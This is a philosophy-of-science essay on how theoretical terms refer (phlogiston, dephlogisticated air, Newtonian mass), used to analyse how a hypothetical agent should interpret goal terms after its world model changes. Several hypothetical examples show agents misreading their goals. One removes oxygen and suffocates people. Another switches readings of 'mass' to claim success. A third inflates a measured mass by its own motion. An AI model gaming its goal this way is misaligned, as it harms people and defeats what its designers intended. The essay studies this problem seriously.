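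What a word refers to depends more on its history than on its spelling. Hao points out in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that physicists introduced "beta particle" for something that comes out of decaying atoms, and only later found that beta particles are electrons. An agent with the goal "keep beta particles in this trap" would turn out to have had a goal about electrons all along. "Neutron", by contrast, has been used for two different particles. Wolfgang Pauli used it in 1930 for an undetected particle that he thought beta decay gives off, now called the neutrino. In 1932 James Chadwick used it for the massive neutral particle he had discovered. An agent told to count neutrons would need to know whether its designers were using the word as Pauli did or as Chadwick did.

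The account does not supply a threshold for applying the word "in", and it gives limited help with a goal about *these* electrons. In 1984 Hans Dehmelt's group in Seattle kept a single positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, in a trap for about three months and named it Priscilla. The name clearly referred to that particle because it was alone in the trap. If two electrons share a trap and their states overlap, there is no fact about which is which afterwards, so a name given to one of them at the start no longer refers to a particular electron.

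### Naming what nobody can point at

Philosophers of science have often objected that a baptism needs something to point at, while theoretical terms refer to things nobody can see. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, replies that Kripke never required pointing. Kripke's own example is Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, the French astronomer who predicted the planet, may have named it before anyone had seen it, as the planet that caused certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. The description fixes the referent at the baptism but does not become the meaning of the name. Neptune would still have been Neptune if something had knocked it off course long ago, so that it disturbed no other planet.

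Raatikainen adds that the theory requires causal links from one speaker to another but does not require any from the object to a speaker. Many critics have attacked a different theory, on which a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. Putnam came to reject the label "causal theory" and, according to the philosopher Ian Hacking, preferred "historical" or "collective".

This answers the objection about pointing, but it means that a theoretical term can fail to refer from its baptism onward. If nothing fits the description that introduces a name, the chain of speakers passes on an empty name. Le Verrier also tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. There is no such planet, and Einstein showed in 1915 that the irregularity comes from the curvature of space and time near the sun. "Vulcan" names nothing because the description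 specified a planet. If Le Verrier had used the name for whatever caused the irregularity, he would have named a curvature, and astronomers could never have discovered that Vulcan did not exist.

### How "phlogiston" could name oxygen

Berent Enç in 1976 and Robert Nola in 1980 argued that the causal theory makes it too easy for a term to refer. Chemists introduced phlogiston to explain burning. If "phlogiston" names whatever causes burning, then it names oxygen, and phlogiston exists after all. *Feyerabend and incommensurability* (Ryan, 2002) discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Dudley Shapere, who said that on the Kripke–Putnam view it seems impossible to show how scientists could ever conclude that they had been mistaken.

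Suppose a designer told an agent in 1775 to remove phlogiston from the air. If the agent adopted this crude causal reading, it would now believe that phlogiston is oxygen and would try to remove the oxygen. It would take the plants out of the room, because they give off oxygen, and light candles, because they use it up. When the candles went out, it would look for a stronger method, and if it succeeded completely, everyone in the room would suffocate.

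This is the reverse of what the designer wanted, because the old theory had the direction of the process backwards. When Priestley described phlogiston entering the air, oxygen was leaving it, so less phlogiston corresponds to more oxygen. The crude reading changes "remove phlogiston" to "remove oxygen". The agent could tell from its records that something had gone wrong, since it would now be aiming for the nitrous air readings that its designer considered the worst. But on the crude reading, it could dismiss the designer's view of those readings as another false belief about phlogiston.

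Oxygen is not the only candidate, because a fire also needs fuel and usually a spark, and these are causes of burning too. Hydrogen is another candidate if we look at what chemists handled instead of what they were trying to explain. Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, argues that we can say without anachronism that the word sometimes referred to hydrogen, though not that it referred to free electrons. In the 1780s Priestley and others did take hydrogen, which they called inflammable air, to be phlogiston. An agent that followed them would remove hydrogen from the air, which would make no practical difference because ordinary air contains only about half a part per million of it.

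### Letting some of the theory back in

Hao adapts an example from Enç to show what is missing from the description "whatever causes this". Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning he finds his teacup broken. He has no reason to say that Snowwhite did or didn't break it unless he has inferred something about the culprit, perhaps from tooth marks on the leaves. An agent needs this kind of information all the time, because it has to recognise the referent of its goal term in situations its designers never saw.

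Nola (1980), in *Fixing the Reference of Theoretical Terms*, concludes that "whatever causes observable effects O" is not a well-formed definition, and that scientists' theoretical beliefs must help to determine the referent. In Hao's account of Nola's proposal, scientists who introduce a term T believe something of this form:

All T have power P, which in circumstances C causes phenomenon O.

For the electron, P could be a negative charge together with the mass-to-charge ratio that Thomson measured, C the conditions in his tube, and O the bending of the rays. Electrons have this power, so the term refers. Phlogiston was supposed to have the power to make a heated body burn by leaving it. Nothing has that power, so "phlogiston" does not refer to anything, including oxygen, which joins the burning body instead of leaving it.

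Nola noticed the odd consequence that nobody could ever discover that T lacks P, because whatever lacks P is not T. If Thomson had included a definite path in P, physicists would have had to conclude in the 1920s that there were no electrons. Nola's repair thus brings back Lewis's problem of fit on a smaller scale, since one clause has to be true instead of a whole theory. Later philosophers developed hybrid theories to say which beliefs belong in that clause.

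Raatikainen thinks the causal theory can handle phlogiston without modification. Kripke allowed that some names work by description, such as "Jack the Ripper", which the police used for whoever had committed most of a series of murders. If a different person had committed each murder, there would have been no Jack the Ripper. Raatikainen suggests that "phlogiston" was a name of this sort and meant, roughly, the substance emitted in combustion. We need to add to this description that the substance must be the same every time, because a burning candle does emit carbon dioxide and water vapour. Burning hydrogen gives off only water vapour, and roasted iron gives off neither, so no single substance fits the description.

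Raatikainen can accept that many scientific words may work like this, because Kuhn and Feyerabend held that every term depends on its theory, and a few stable terms, such as "water" and "gold", are enough to refute them. But an agent needs the particular terms in its goal to be stable. If "phlogiston" works like "Jack the Ripper", the agent will not suffocate anyone, but it will have nothing to remove, as under Lewis's strict definition.

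Putnam tried to separate terms that refer from terms that don't with his principle of the benefit of the doubt. If a description fails because the speaker had false beliefs, we should assume that the speaker would accept a reasonable reformulation of it. Bohr's description of the electron was wrong, but he accepted corrections to it, so his word referred. Putnam denied that any reasonable reformulation would turn phlogiston into oxygen. Hao objects that Putnam never says what makes a reformulation reasonable, and Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, still regards drawing a principled line between successful and failed reference as the central challenge.

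An agent whose designers are still alive could ask them. If it told them that "phlogiston" had referred to oxygen and that it was about to remove the oxygen, they would object at once. They would probably be happy for it to add oxygen instead. But adding oxygen would be a new goal, not a corrected description of phlogiston, and they would choose it because it served the purpose they had wanted phlogiston removed for.

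### One sample, several kinds

A Siberian tiger is a sample of Siberian tigers, but also of tigers, cats and mammals. When someone points at one to introduce a word, the pointing does not show which of these kinds the word is for. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", because we need to know whether the speaker is naming the animal as a tiger, as a cat or as a mammal.

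Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend the causal theory, concede that the baptiser must have some general category in mind, such as "animal". Raatikainen considers this a small concession, because the category is nowhere near enough to identify the referent, and people who borrow the word later do not need to know it. But a category that general solves only part of the problem. "Animal" rules out the tiger's stripes or its cage, but it does not settle whether the word refers to tigers, Siberian tigers or mammals.

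The electron goal faces this problem too. The particles in Thomson's tube were electrons, but they were also negatively charged particles, and leptons, a family that includes the muon, which has the same charge as the electron and about 207 times its mass. Nobody in 1897 could have said which of these kinds the word referred to, because physicists did not discover the muon until the 1930s. Thomson's measured charge-to-mass ratio excludes the muon. So even here the sample fixes the reference only in combination with a description, though a very short one that happened to be correct.

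Putnam holds that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties. The important property is usually composition, but he says that importance depends on our interests. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this commits Putnam to a weaker view than people usually attribute to him, and that the weaker view does not guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when beliefs change.

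Samples can also turn out to be mixed. Chemists discovered that jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and the word now covers both. Kripke says that if samples of gold proved to be mixed, we may decide that there are two kinds of gold, or we may drop the word. Ryan discusses a similar example from the philosopher Hugh Mellor. Humphry Davy, who named chlorine, took it to be a single element, but its atoms come in two weights, chlorine-35 and chlorine-37. Chemists had used atomic weight to tell elements apart, so they could have said that Davy had found two elements. They chose to go by atomic number, so "chlorine" covers both. An agent told to fill a flask with chlorine can therefore use any mixture of the two. But the difference matters a great deal for some reactor designs, because chlorine-35 absorbs far more neutrons.

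The caloric goal raises the same problem for quantities. Kripke says that we identify heat as whatever gives us the sensation of warmth, and that this turned out to be the motion of molecules. Lavoisier defined caloric in much the same way. If we ignore his claim that it is a fluid, an agent told to keep caloric in the room should maintain the motion of the molecules there. But this could mean maintaining either the total motion or the average per molecule. In the leaky room, the occupants stay warm only if the agent maintains the average, but the agent cannot determine from the sensation of warmth whether "caloric" named the average or the total.

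### Goals taught by examples

Designers might avoid theoretical words altogether and teach the goal with examples. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a version of the causal theory that fits this method well, which Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, explains. It uses samples of the kind, foils (things that do not belong to it), and a list of properties that all the samples have and that each foil at least partly lacks. Something belongs to the kind if it has the inner constitution that

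- helps to cause each of the listed properties in every sample, and
- is absent from every foil.

Suppose the designer in 1775 shows the agent some jars of "good air" and tells it to make more. The samples are fresh air, air that plants have restored, and the gas from Priestley's red calx. The foils are air in which a candle has gone out, air that mice have breathed until they collapsed, and the carbon dioxide above a brewer's vat. The listed properties are that candles burn in the air, mice live in it, and it shrinks when mixed with nitrous air. Only the samples contain enough oxygen, so the agent would learn to add oxygen, whether or not it had ever believed in phlogiston. This is a much better result than either reading of the word "phlogiston" gave.

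But the good jars also belong to another kind, air that is safe to breathe. In this collection, every jar with enough oxygen is also safe. A candle burns in air with the normal amount of oxygen and half a per cent of carbon monoxide, and that air passes the nitrous air test, but it can kill a person within about half an hour. By the Stanford–Kitcher rule it is still good air, because it has the constitution that the samples share.

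The designer could rule it out by adding a jar of it to the foils, but in 1775 had no reason to think of doing so. Chemists did not identify carbon monoxide until about 1800. More importantly, the phlogiston theory explained both burning and breathing by the air's capacity to take up phlogiston, so air that was good for one should have been good for the other. Testing for the two separately therefore looked unnecessary, and a designer who does not suspect that there are two kinds cannot choose foils to separate them.

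Brigandt doubts that samples and foils are enough to fix the reference even of scientists' own terms. Evolutionary biologists call structures in two species homologous if both derive from the same structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. Some developmental biologists also apply the word to repeated structures within one body, such as the vertebrae of a spine. The evolutionary biologists' usage is narrower because they wanted to compare species, not because they listed vertebrae as foils. The developmental biologists wanted to explain why the same structure keeps developing. Brigandt argues that these purposes help to determine what the word refers to in each field. Similarly, the designer's purpose would determine whether "good air" meant air for lamps or air for patients, but a lamp maker and a doctor could have taught the agent with exactly the same jars.

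## Terms that refer partly to two things: Field on mass, 1973–1977

Newton's evidence about mass had the same weakness as the evidence from the jars of good air. Every body he weighed had both a rest mass and a relativistic mass, and no balance he could have built would have shown the difference. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the American philosopher Hartry Field argued that nothing else about Newton's use of the word "mass" picks out one of the two. He concluded that the word referred partly to each.

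### Newton's claims on two readings

Field calls rest mass (m₀) "proper mass". Relativistic mass is γm₀, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and v is the body's speed relative to whoever is measuring. To test one of Newton's sentences, we can replace "mass" with each quantity in turn and ask whether the result is true according to relativity.

Some sentences are true on both readings of "mass". Field's examples include a report that an object on a pan balance has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, and the general claim that accelerating a body from one given velocity to another takes more force if its mass is greater.

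Newton accepted two principles that his mechanics needs, but neither relativistic mass nor rest mass makes both true, as long as "momentum" and "velocity" keep their ordinary senses. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, because momentum is γm₀v, where m₀ is rest mass. "Mass is the same for all observers" is true only of rest mass.

| Newtonian claim | With rest mass | With relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
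|---|---|---|---|
| This object's mass is between 1.21 and 1.22 kg | True | True | Determinately true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Mass is the same for all observers | True | False | Neither |
| The last two claims are both true | False | False | Determinately false |
| When bodies join, their masses add | False | True | Neither |
| Heating a body leaves its mass unchanged | False | False | Determinately false |

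The last two rows extend Field's examples. The row on joined bodies comes from *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015), and the row on heating comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Heating a body increases its rest mass and therefore its relativistic mass.

"Force is mass times acceleration" also fails on both readings, at least as a general law. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, gives the force as γ³m₀a for acceleration along the body's path and γm₀a for acceleration at right angles to it. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so accelerating a 1 kg body at one metre per second squared takes a push of 1.95 newtons along its path but only 1.25 newtons from the side. Relativistic mass gives the right answer only for the sideways push, and rest mass gives it for neither. Petkov, in *On Relativistic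 Mass*, notes that Einstein defined "longitudinal" and "transverse" masses in 1905, though he later avoided the idea. So at very high speeds, a body's resistance to acceleration does not identify one quantity as its mass.

### Why Newton's usage does not decide

A description theorist would look for the quantity that best fits Newton's beliefs. But the two principles fit different quantities, and Field saw no basis for treating one principle as part of what Newton meant by "mass" and the other as a mistaken belief about mass.

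The causal history does not help either. Newton could have referred to rest mass, or to relativistic mass, despite his false beliefs if his use of the word had been causally connected to only one of them. But wherever he encountered one, he encountered the other in almost exactly the same amount. The comet of 1680, one of the fastest bodies whose orbit he worked out, passed the sun at roughly 530 kilometres per second. Even at that speed, its rest mass and relativistic mass differed by less than two parts in a million.

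Asking Newton which quantity he meant would not have settled the matter either. Field thought that "mass" is ambiguous in modern physics, meaning that each time a physicist uses it, it refers to one quantity or the other, and the physicist can say which. When Newton used the word, even a single use was indeterminate between the two. This matters for an agent told to increase a body's mass. If its designer is a modern physicist, the agent can ask which quantity the designer had in mind. A designer from 1700 would have had neither in mind. After learning relativity, this designer could choose one, but that would be a new decision rather than a report of what the instruction originally meant.

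In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field uses an older example to argue against saying that Newton's word referred to nothing. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, which are almost perfectly proportional on the surface of the earth. But a 3 kg stone on the moon has three times the mass of a 1 kg stone on the earth and only about half the weight. Field holds that there is no fact about whether the stone on the moon is "heavier" in the old sense. Yet if "heavier than" had stood for nothing, nobody before Newton would ever have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which Field finds hard to accept. He prefers to say that the phrase "sort of stood for" both relations, having more mass and having more weight. He says that Newton in effect discovered this about "heavier than", and that Einstein discovered the same about "more massive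 than".

### Partial denotation and refinement

Partial denotation is Field's relation between a term and each of several things, none of which it determinately refers to. Newton's word, he wrote, "partially denoted proper mass and partially denoted relativistic mass". To get from words to whole sentences, we need the idea of an admissible assignment, which gives each term one of the things it partially denotes. A sentence is then

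- determinately true if it is true on every admissible assignment,
- determinately false if it is false on every one, and
- neither if it is true on some and false on others.

A word with a single referent allows only one assignment, so for such words the rules give the ordinary notions of truth and falsity.

An assignment has to use the same reading of a term throughout a sentence. This is why Newton's two principles are determinately false when joined by "and", though neither is determinately false alone. This requirement also stops an agent from switching readings to claim success. Suppose the goal is to increase the mass of body A without changing the mass of body B, and the agent speeds up both. The agent has changed B's relativistic mass and has not increased A's rest mass, so it fails on both readings and has determinately failed. It could claim success only by reading "mass" as relativistic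 mass for A and rest mass for B.

In his later paper, Field applies the same idea to groups of words. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom about an isolated community that develops complex numbers and writes "/" and "\" for the two square roots of −1. The two roots behave identically in all of mathematics, so nothing settles which root "/" stands for. But the community's rules require "/" and "\" to stand for different roots, so an interpretation has to assign roots to both symbols together.

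Scientists often reduce the indeterminacy later. In what Field calls denotational refinement, a term comes to partially denote only some of the things it partially denoted before a change of theory. He describes the case of mass as a double refinement, because physicists replaced Newton's one term with two more precise ones after relativity. Refinement cannot change a determinate truth value, since a sentence that is true on every assignment, or false on every assignment, remains so when some assignments are removed. Newton's statements about the results of weighing therefore remain true, and physicists can compare his theory with Einstein's sentence by sentence. Kuhn's view that "mass" has different referents in the two theories does not allow such a simple comparison.

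Field thought that many of our current terms are referentially indeterminate too. David Papineau argued in 1979 that, if so, we have no reason to expect any sentence to be determinately true. This goes too far, because a sentence can be true on every assignment even if its terms are indeterminate. If a future theory splits rest mass into two quantities, and both lie between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms for the object on the balance, the report of its weight is still true on either assignment. Papineau's objection does show that nobody can be certain of having found all the assignments, because a sentence that looks determinately true or false today could turn out to depend on a distinction that physicists have not yet drawn.

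An agent might suspect this before it had a better theory. Field's example is the Ricci tensor, a quantity physicists use to describe the curvature of space and time. They generally believe it makes no sense at very small scales, but they do not yet know what will replace it. An agent with such a term in its goal could expect problems with it without being able to list the candidates.

An agent with Newton's physics that examined its goal by checking whether "mass" refers to mass would find nothing wrong. Field argues that the sentence "'mass' refers to mass" is determinately true even when "mass" has no definite referent. Speakers accept the sentence as a rule for using "refers", so whichever quantity we assign to "mass", we have to interpret "refers" to match.

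### Making a one-kilogram body more massive

A hypothetical agent has the Newtonian goal of increasing the mass of a body that has a rest mass of 1 kg and is lying still in a laboratory. The agent has some iron plates and a very powerful accelerator.

| What the agent does | Rest mass | Relativistic mass in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the body alone | 1.00 kg | 1.00 kg |
| Accelerates it to 0.6c | 1.00 kg | 1.25 kg |
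| Bolts on a 0.1 kg plate | 1.10 kg | 1.10 kg |
| Bolts on a 0.3 kg plate | 1.30 kg | 1.30 kg |

The 0.3 kg plate ranks first on both readings, above the 0.1 kg plate, the accelerator and doing nothing, so an agent that has it doesn't need to know which quantity its goal refers to. An agent that has only the 0.1 kg plate does need to know, because that plate is better by rest mass and the accelerator is better by relativistic mass. On Field's account, there is no fact about which of them makes the body more massive in Newton's sense.

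The goal therefore gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Unranked options are not equally good. If the accelerator and the 0.1 kg plate were equally good, a 0.11 kg plate would be better than the accelerator, because it is better than the smaller plate. But the accelerator still ranks higher by relativistic mass, so the goal leaves that pair unranked too.

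Compared with doing nothing, using the accelerator is better on one reading and makes no difference on the other. So "the body's mass has increased" is neither determinately true nor determinately false, but "its mass is at least as great as before" is determinately true. The agent still has reason not to use the accelerator. A 1 kg body moving at 0.6c has about as much kinetic energy as five megatons of TNT releases, so accelerating it would take a great deal of energy and be very dangerous to anyone nearby, for a result that may not count as an increase.

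### Completing the ranking

Field's semantics is about which sentences are true. He did not offer it as a theory of choice, so any rule for what the agent should do about the unranked pairs is an addition to it.

The smallest addition is to let the agent make a change only if it is an improvement on every reading. The agent would then attach either plate and leave the accelerator off. This rule is cautious, but its result depends on the starting state. If the body is at rest with the 0.1 kg plate attached, the agent will not remove the plate and accelerate the body. If the body arrives without a plate, already moving at 0.6c, the agent will not stop it to attach one.

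A more permissive agent might allow itself any change that is not determinately for the worse. Suppose it starts with a 0.2 kg plate attached, so that both masses are 1.2 kg. It removes the plate and accelerates the body, which gives 1 kg on one reading and 1.25 kg on the other. Then it brings the body to rest and attaches the 0.1 kg plate, so that both masses are 1.1 kg. Neither step was determinately for the worse, but the body now has less mass on both readings than it had at the start. To avoid this, the agent has to remember the options it has already given up.

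Averaging removes the gaps altogether. In his 2011 work on ontological crises, Peter de Blanc also averages utilities, but over the states of a new model. Here the agent could give relativistic mass a weight of w and rest mass a weight of 1 − w. Accelerating the body to 0.6c then scores 1 + 0.25w, and attaching a plate of x kilograms scores 1 + x. With equal weights, the agent prefers accelerating the body to attaching any plate lighter than 0.125 kg.

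Relativistic mass can dominate a weighted average even if its weight is tiny, because it grows without limit as a body's speed approaches that of light. At 99.9999 per cent of the speed of light, γ is about 707, so with a weight of one per cent on relativistic mass, accelerating a 1 kg body to that speed raises the average more than adding 7 kg of iron does. Averaging also needs a common unit. Both kinds of mass are measured in kilograms, but energy and entropy have different units, so an agent with "caloric" in its goal would first have to decide how many joules to count as equal to one joule per kelvin.

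This is also the furthest departure from Field. On his view, w cannot be the probability that Newton's word really referred to relativistic mass, because there is no hidden fact about whether it did. He distinguishes questions that nobody can answer from questions that have no answer, and illustrates the difference with a dispute between Einstein and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. Both agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein thought there was not. An agent could still use w to express how much its designers would care about each quantity if they knew of both. It would then need evidence about the designers' wishes, rather than more evidence about what Newton's word referred to.

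An agent that stipulates one reading is carrying out for itself what Field called refinement. Whichever reading it picks, it will keep every ranking on which the two readings agreed. But Field used refinement to describe how scientific vocabulary changes, and he gave no rule for choosing between refinements. Two agents could start with the same Newtonian goal, learn the same physics and refine "mass" differently. One would then choose the 0.1 kg plate and the other the accelerator, and neither would have made a mistake about physics or about Newton.

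### Earman and Fine's reply

In *Against Indeterminacy* (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine accepted that partial reference is possible in principle but denied that Field's example, "mass", is a case of it. Rivadulla, who considers them basically correct, quotes their claim of "strong evidence" that the Newtonian term has the same denotation as "proper mass". Earman and Fine also rejected Field's view that the word is ambiguous today, and held that in modern physics it refers only to rest mass.

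Rivadulla sets out the physics that favours this reading. In relativity, a body's energy E and momentum p belong to a single quantity with four components. Different observers measure different values for the components, but they all agree on this combination:

(E/c)² − p² = m₀²c²

In units where the speed of light is 1, our 1 kg body at 0.6c has an energy of 1.25 and a momentum of 0.75. The square of its energy minus the square of its momentum is 1.5625 − 0.5625 = 1, the same as when the body is at rest with an energy of 1 and no momentum. Rivadulla concludes that mass is an intrinsic property of a body, like electric charge, and that the word "mass" kept its referent when the theory changed. On this view, Einstein discovered new properties of the same quantity Newton was talking about.

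The four-component treatment also weakens Field's main argument. It defines a body's velocity using time on the body's own clock. At 0.6c, that clock advances 0.8 seconds for every second in the laboratory, so the body covers 0.6 light-seconds in 0.8 seconds of its own time, a velocity of 0.75c. Multiplying this by the rest mass of 1 kg gives the correct momentum. If "velocity" means this, then both "momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass is the same for all observers" are true of rest mass.

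But this only works because we have changed what "velocity" refers to. Newton assumed that all clocks keep the same time, so his word for velocity has two successors as well. We therefore have to compare whole assignments, as with "/" and "\". If we pair rest mass with own-clock velocity, both of Field's principles hold, but masses don't add. If we pair relativistic mass with ordinary velocity, masses add and the formula for momentum holds, but mass is not the same for all observers. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* takes Newton's "mass" to refer to rest mass and accepts that he was wrong about additivity. That is reasonable, but Newton introduced mass as the quantity of matter, and it is odd for a quantity of matter not to add up. Earman and Fine have a better case than Field's two sentences suggest, though it still depends on which of Newton's beliefs we think he could most easily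 have given up.

Delhôtel (2018) goes further in *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, arguing that concentrating on the concept of mass cannot settle the dispute over incommensurability.

Modern usage is even weaker evidence of what Newton meant. Einstein advised against relativistic mass in a 1948 letter, saying that "no clear definition" of it could be given. Yet the physicist Max Born still wrote in 1962 that a body's mass becomes infinite at the speed of light, and the physicist T. R. Sandin defended the concept in 1991 for its beauty and simplicity. An agent that deferred to textbooks might have used the accelerator in one decade and switched it off in another, though nobody had learned anything new about Newton or about what the agent's designers wanted. Current usage is good evidence of what the designers meant if they are physicists working today,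 but very weak evidence of what someone meant by a goal written down in 1700.

The invariance of rest mass gives an agent a better reason to choose it as the quantity its goal concerns. If the goal concerns relativistic mass as the agent measures it, the agent can change that mass without touching the body. It can fly past at 0.6c and measure the body's relativistic mass as 1.25 kg. Few designers would accept that as success, whatever "mass" referred to in 1700. An agent whose goal concerns rest mass can't succeed this way, because its own motion doesn't change the body's rest mass.

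Even if the designer chooses rest mass, the agent can still use speed to increase it. Suppose the body is a sealed box containing two half-kilogram weights, and the agent makes them circle in opposite directions at 0.6c. The box stays where it is, but the energy of the weights' motion counts towards its rest mass, which rises by about a quarter of a kilogram. A designer who wanted ballast might be satisfied, as long as the box held together, because it would weigh more, but a designer who wanted more iron would not be.

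## Reference that varies from one use to the next: Kitcher on Priestley, 1978–2005

On Field's account, every time Newton used the word "mass", nothing settled which quantity he meant. In 1978 Philip Kitcher proposed that some discarded terms work differently, and that the same phrase might refer to a real gas on one page of a book and to nothing on the next. His main example is "dephlogisticated air", Priestley's name for the gas he got from the red calx of mercury.

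### One phrase, two kinds of use

Kitcher holds that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen in some uses and to nothing in others. Both simpler answers are hard to accept. If the phrase never referred to anything, Priestley never said anything true by using it, although he had collected oxygen and tested it carefully. If it always referred to oxygen, it did so even when he was explaining the phlogiston theory. Bishop and Stich (1998) set out and criticise Kitcher's answer in *The Flight to Reference*.

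In some of these uses, Priestley intended to refer to what is left of air after removing the substance that burning bodies emit. There is no such substance, so these uses referred to nothing. In others, he intended to refer to the gas in front of him. After breathing some of it, he wrote that his breast "felt peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards". He was describing the effect of the gas he had inhaled, which was oxygen.

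In *Speaker's Reference, Theoretical Terms and Continuity of Paradigms*, Alasti quotes another of Kitcher's examples, a report by Cavendish. Cavendish exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air and examined the liquid that condensed. If the gas left over was "not much phlogisticated", the liquid contained a little nitrous acid. If the gas was almost entirely phlogisticated, the liquid seemed to be pure water. A modern chemist can accept this report by taking inflammable air to be hydrogen and dephlogisticated air to be oxygen. In the first case, some oxygen is left over and combines with traces of nitrogen to form the acid. In the second, the hydrogen has used up the oxygen.

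Priestley's account of his discovery supports Kitcher, because Priestley followed the same gas for seven months while changing his mind about what it was. In October 1774 he took it for a modified form of nitrous air in which candles burn but animals cannot live. In November he found that a candle still burned in it after much more shaking in water than modified nitrous air could stand, and decided the two were different. On 1 March 1775 he concluded that it was as good as common air, and he told a friend he was satisfied it *was* common air. He decided it was better only later that month. Throughout, he could refer to the gas as the air from the calx, well before he described it in terms of phlogiston.

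### Reference potential

Kitcher traces every successful use of a term back to an initiating event. In such an event, someone is in causal contact with a thing, or intends to refer to whatever fits a description. In his 1993 book, which Bishop and Stich quote, he distinguishes three ways in which a use can get its referent:

- **Descriptive:** the speaker's main intention is to refer to whatever fits a particular description.
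- **Baptismal:** the speaker's main intention is to refer to something present, or to a set of things that includes it.
- **Conformist:** the speaker's main intention is to use the term as other people do, or as the speaker did before. The referent then depends on an earlier descriptive or baptismal use.

A term's reference potential, for a given speaker, is the set of events that the speaker is disposed to accept as initiating events for uses of the term. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, contrasts this with a single baptism from which all later uses descend. He thinks that scientists keep renewing and extending the connections between their words and the world. Scientists in two laboratories may identify a substance by different ways of making it. If they use the same word, they assume that both methods yield the same thing. Priestley wrongly assumed that the gas from the calx was air without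 phlogiston.

This gives Kitcher a mild version of incommensurability. No term of modern chemistry has the same reference potential as "dephlogisticated air", so no single term translates it in every use. But a modern chemist can still state what each of Priestley's uses referred to, if anything.

A reference potential can also change gradually. Scientists add an event when they find a new way to identify the referent, and drop one when they learn that it involved something else. Kitcher points out that a term can eventually lose every event it started with, even though each stage keeps some events from the one before. An agent that revised its goal term this way could end up with an entirely different goal, even if no single revision looked like a change of goal.

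### Choosing the best explanation

To find out what a speaker referred to on a particular occasion, Kitcher asks which hypothesis best explains why the speaker said what they did. The explanation has to follow the philosopher Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, which is to assume that the speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings are related to one another much as the interpreter's own are.

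Kitcher applies the rule to early geneticists who denied that genes were pieces of chromosomes. He argues that they were still referring to pieces of chromosomes, because what they said makes most sense if they were talking about the things whose effects they followed in breeding experiments, and those things were pieces of chromosomes. So a whole community can share a false belief about a thing and still refer to it, as long as nobody uses that belief to fix the reference.

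A scientist may want to talk about the same thing as everyone else, to pick out a natural kind, and to be able to specify what the term refers to. These aims can conflict, and Kitcher illustrates one conflict with two imaginary soliloquies. In both, the scientist hopes that a description fits a natural kind, but in the first the scientist will give up the description if it doesn't, and in the second will keep it anyway. Kitcher thinks that some statements make more sense if we suppose the scientist had the first soliloquy in mind, and others if we suppose the second, though scientists rarely choose consciously.

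### The charge of hindsight

An interpreter in 1775 who accepted the phlogiston theory would have seen no reason to divide Priestley's uses, because they would have taken the gas in the jar to be air without phlogiston. The division only becomes useful once we know that there is no phlogiston. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, calls this the retrospection problem: modern interpreters, rather than the historical scientists, select the beliefs that fix the reference.

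Some hindsight is harmless. We need modern chemistry to know that the jar contained oxygen, just as we need it to know that Archimedes' word for gold referred to the element with atomic number 79. But we need evidence about Priestley, not modern chemistry, to know whether he meant the contents of the jar or air without phlogiston in a given sentence.

The philosopher Christina McLeish argued in 2005 that no suitable evidence exists for deciding which of Priestley's uses referred successfully. If we sort them by what we now believe, we make his success depend on our minds instead of his, which violates the principle of humanity. If we rely on his physical contact with the gas, we run into the qua problem: the sample was oxygen, but it was also a gas and a kind of air fit to breathe, and contact alone doesn't settle which of these he referred to. We could also ask what Priestley would have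 said if he had learned that phlogiston does not exist. It is doubtful that this question has an answer, and McLeish sees no reason why what he would have said should determine what he actually referred to.

Priestley's later life makes the last question especially hard. He knew Lavoisier's arguments well and defended phlogiston until he died in 1804. He never had to choose between the gas and the description, because he never accepted that the description did not fit the gas.

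Under Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt, we interpret earlier scientists, whenever reasonably possible, as referring to things that current science accepts. Igor Douven raised a similar objection to this principle in 2000. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, he argued that it still lacked a justification.

### Uses with no dominant intention

Kitcher's division also requires each use to have one main intention behind it. Serebrinsky and Borge (2021), in *Términos teóricos y teorías híbridas de la referencia*, object that phlogiston chemists switched between the two kinds of use, even in their inferences, without any visible pattern. They cite Stathis Psillos, who found no sign in the chemists' writings that they considered their terms ambiguous.

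The difficulty is clearest in an argument that Priestley would have accepted:

1. Dephlogisticated air is air that has lost its phlogiston.
2. The gas in this jar is dephlogisticated air.
3. So the gas in this jar is air that has lost its phlogiston.

If the phrase is descriptive in the first line and baptismal in the second, the argument equivocates and the conclusion does not follow. But Priestley was making a factual mistake about what was in the jar, not confusing two meanings. The discovery he announced was that this gas and air with very little phlogiston were the same thing, so it is artificial to say that he mainly meant one of them.

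Serebrinsky and Borge also doubt that single uses can have referents of their own. A baptism has to attach a thing to a repeatable word, because nobody can pass on a particular sound or ink mark. This is a good reason to think that a use gets its referent through the word, but it is less clearly a reason to think that every use of a word has the same referent, since the referents of "I" and "here" change from one use to the next.

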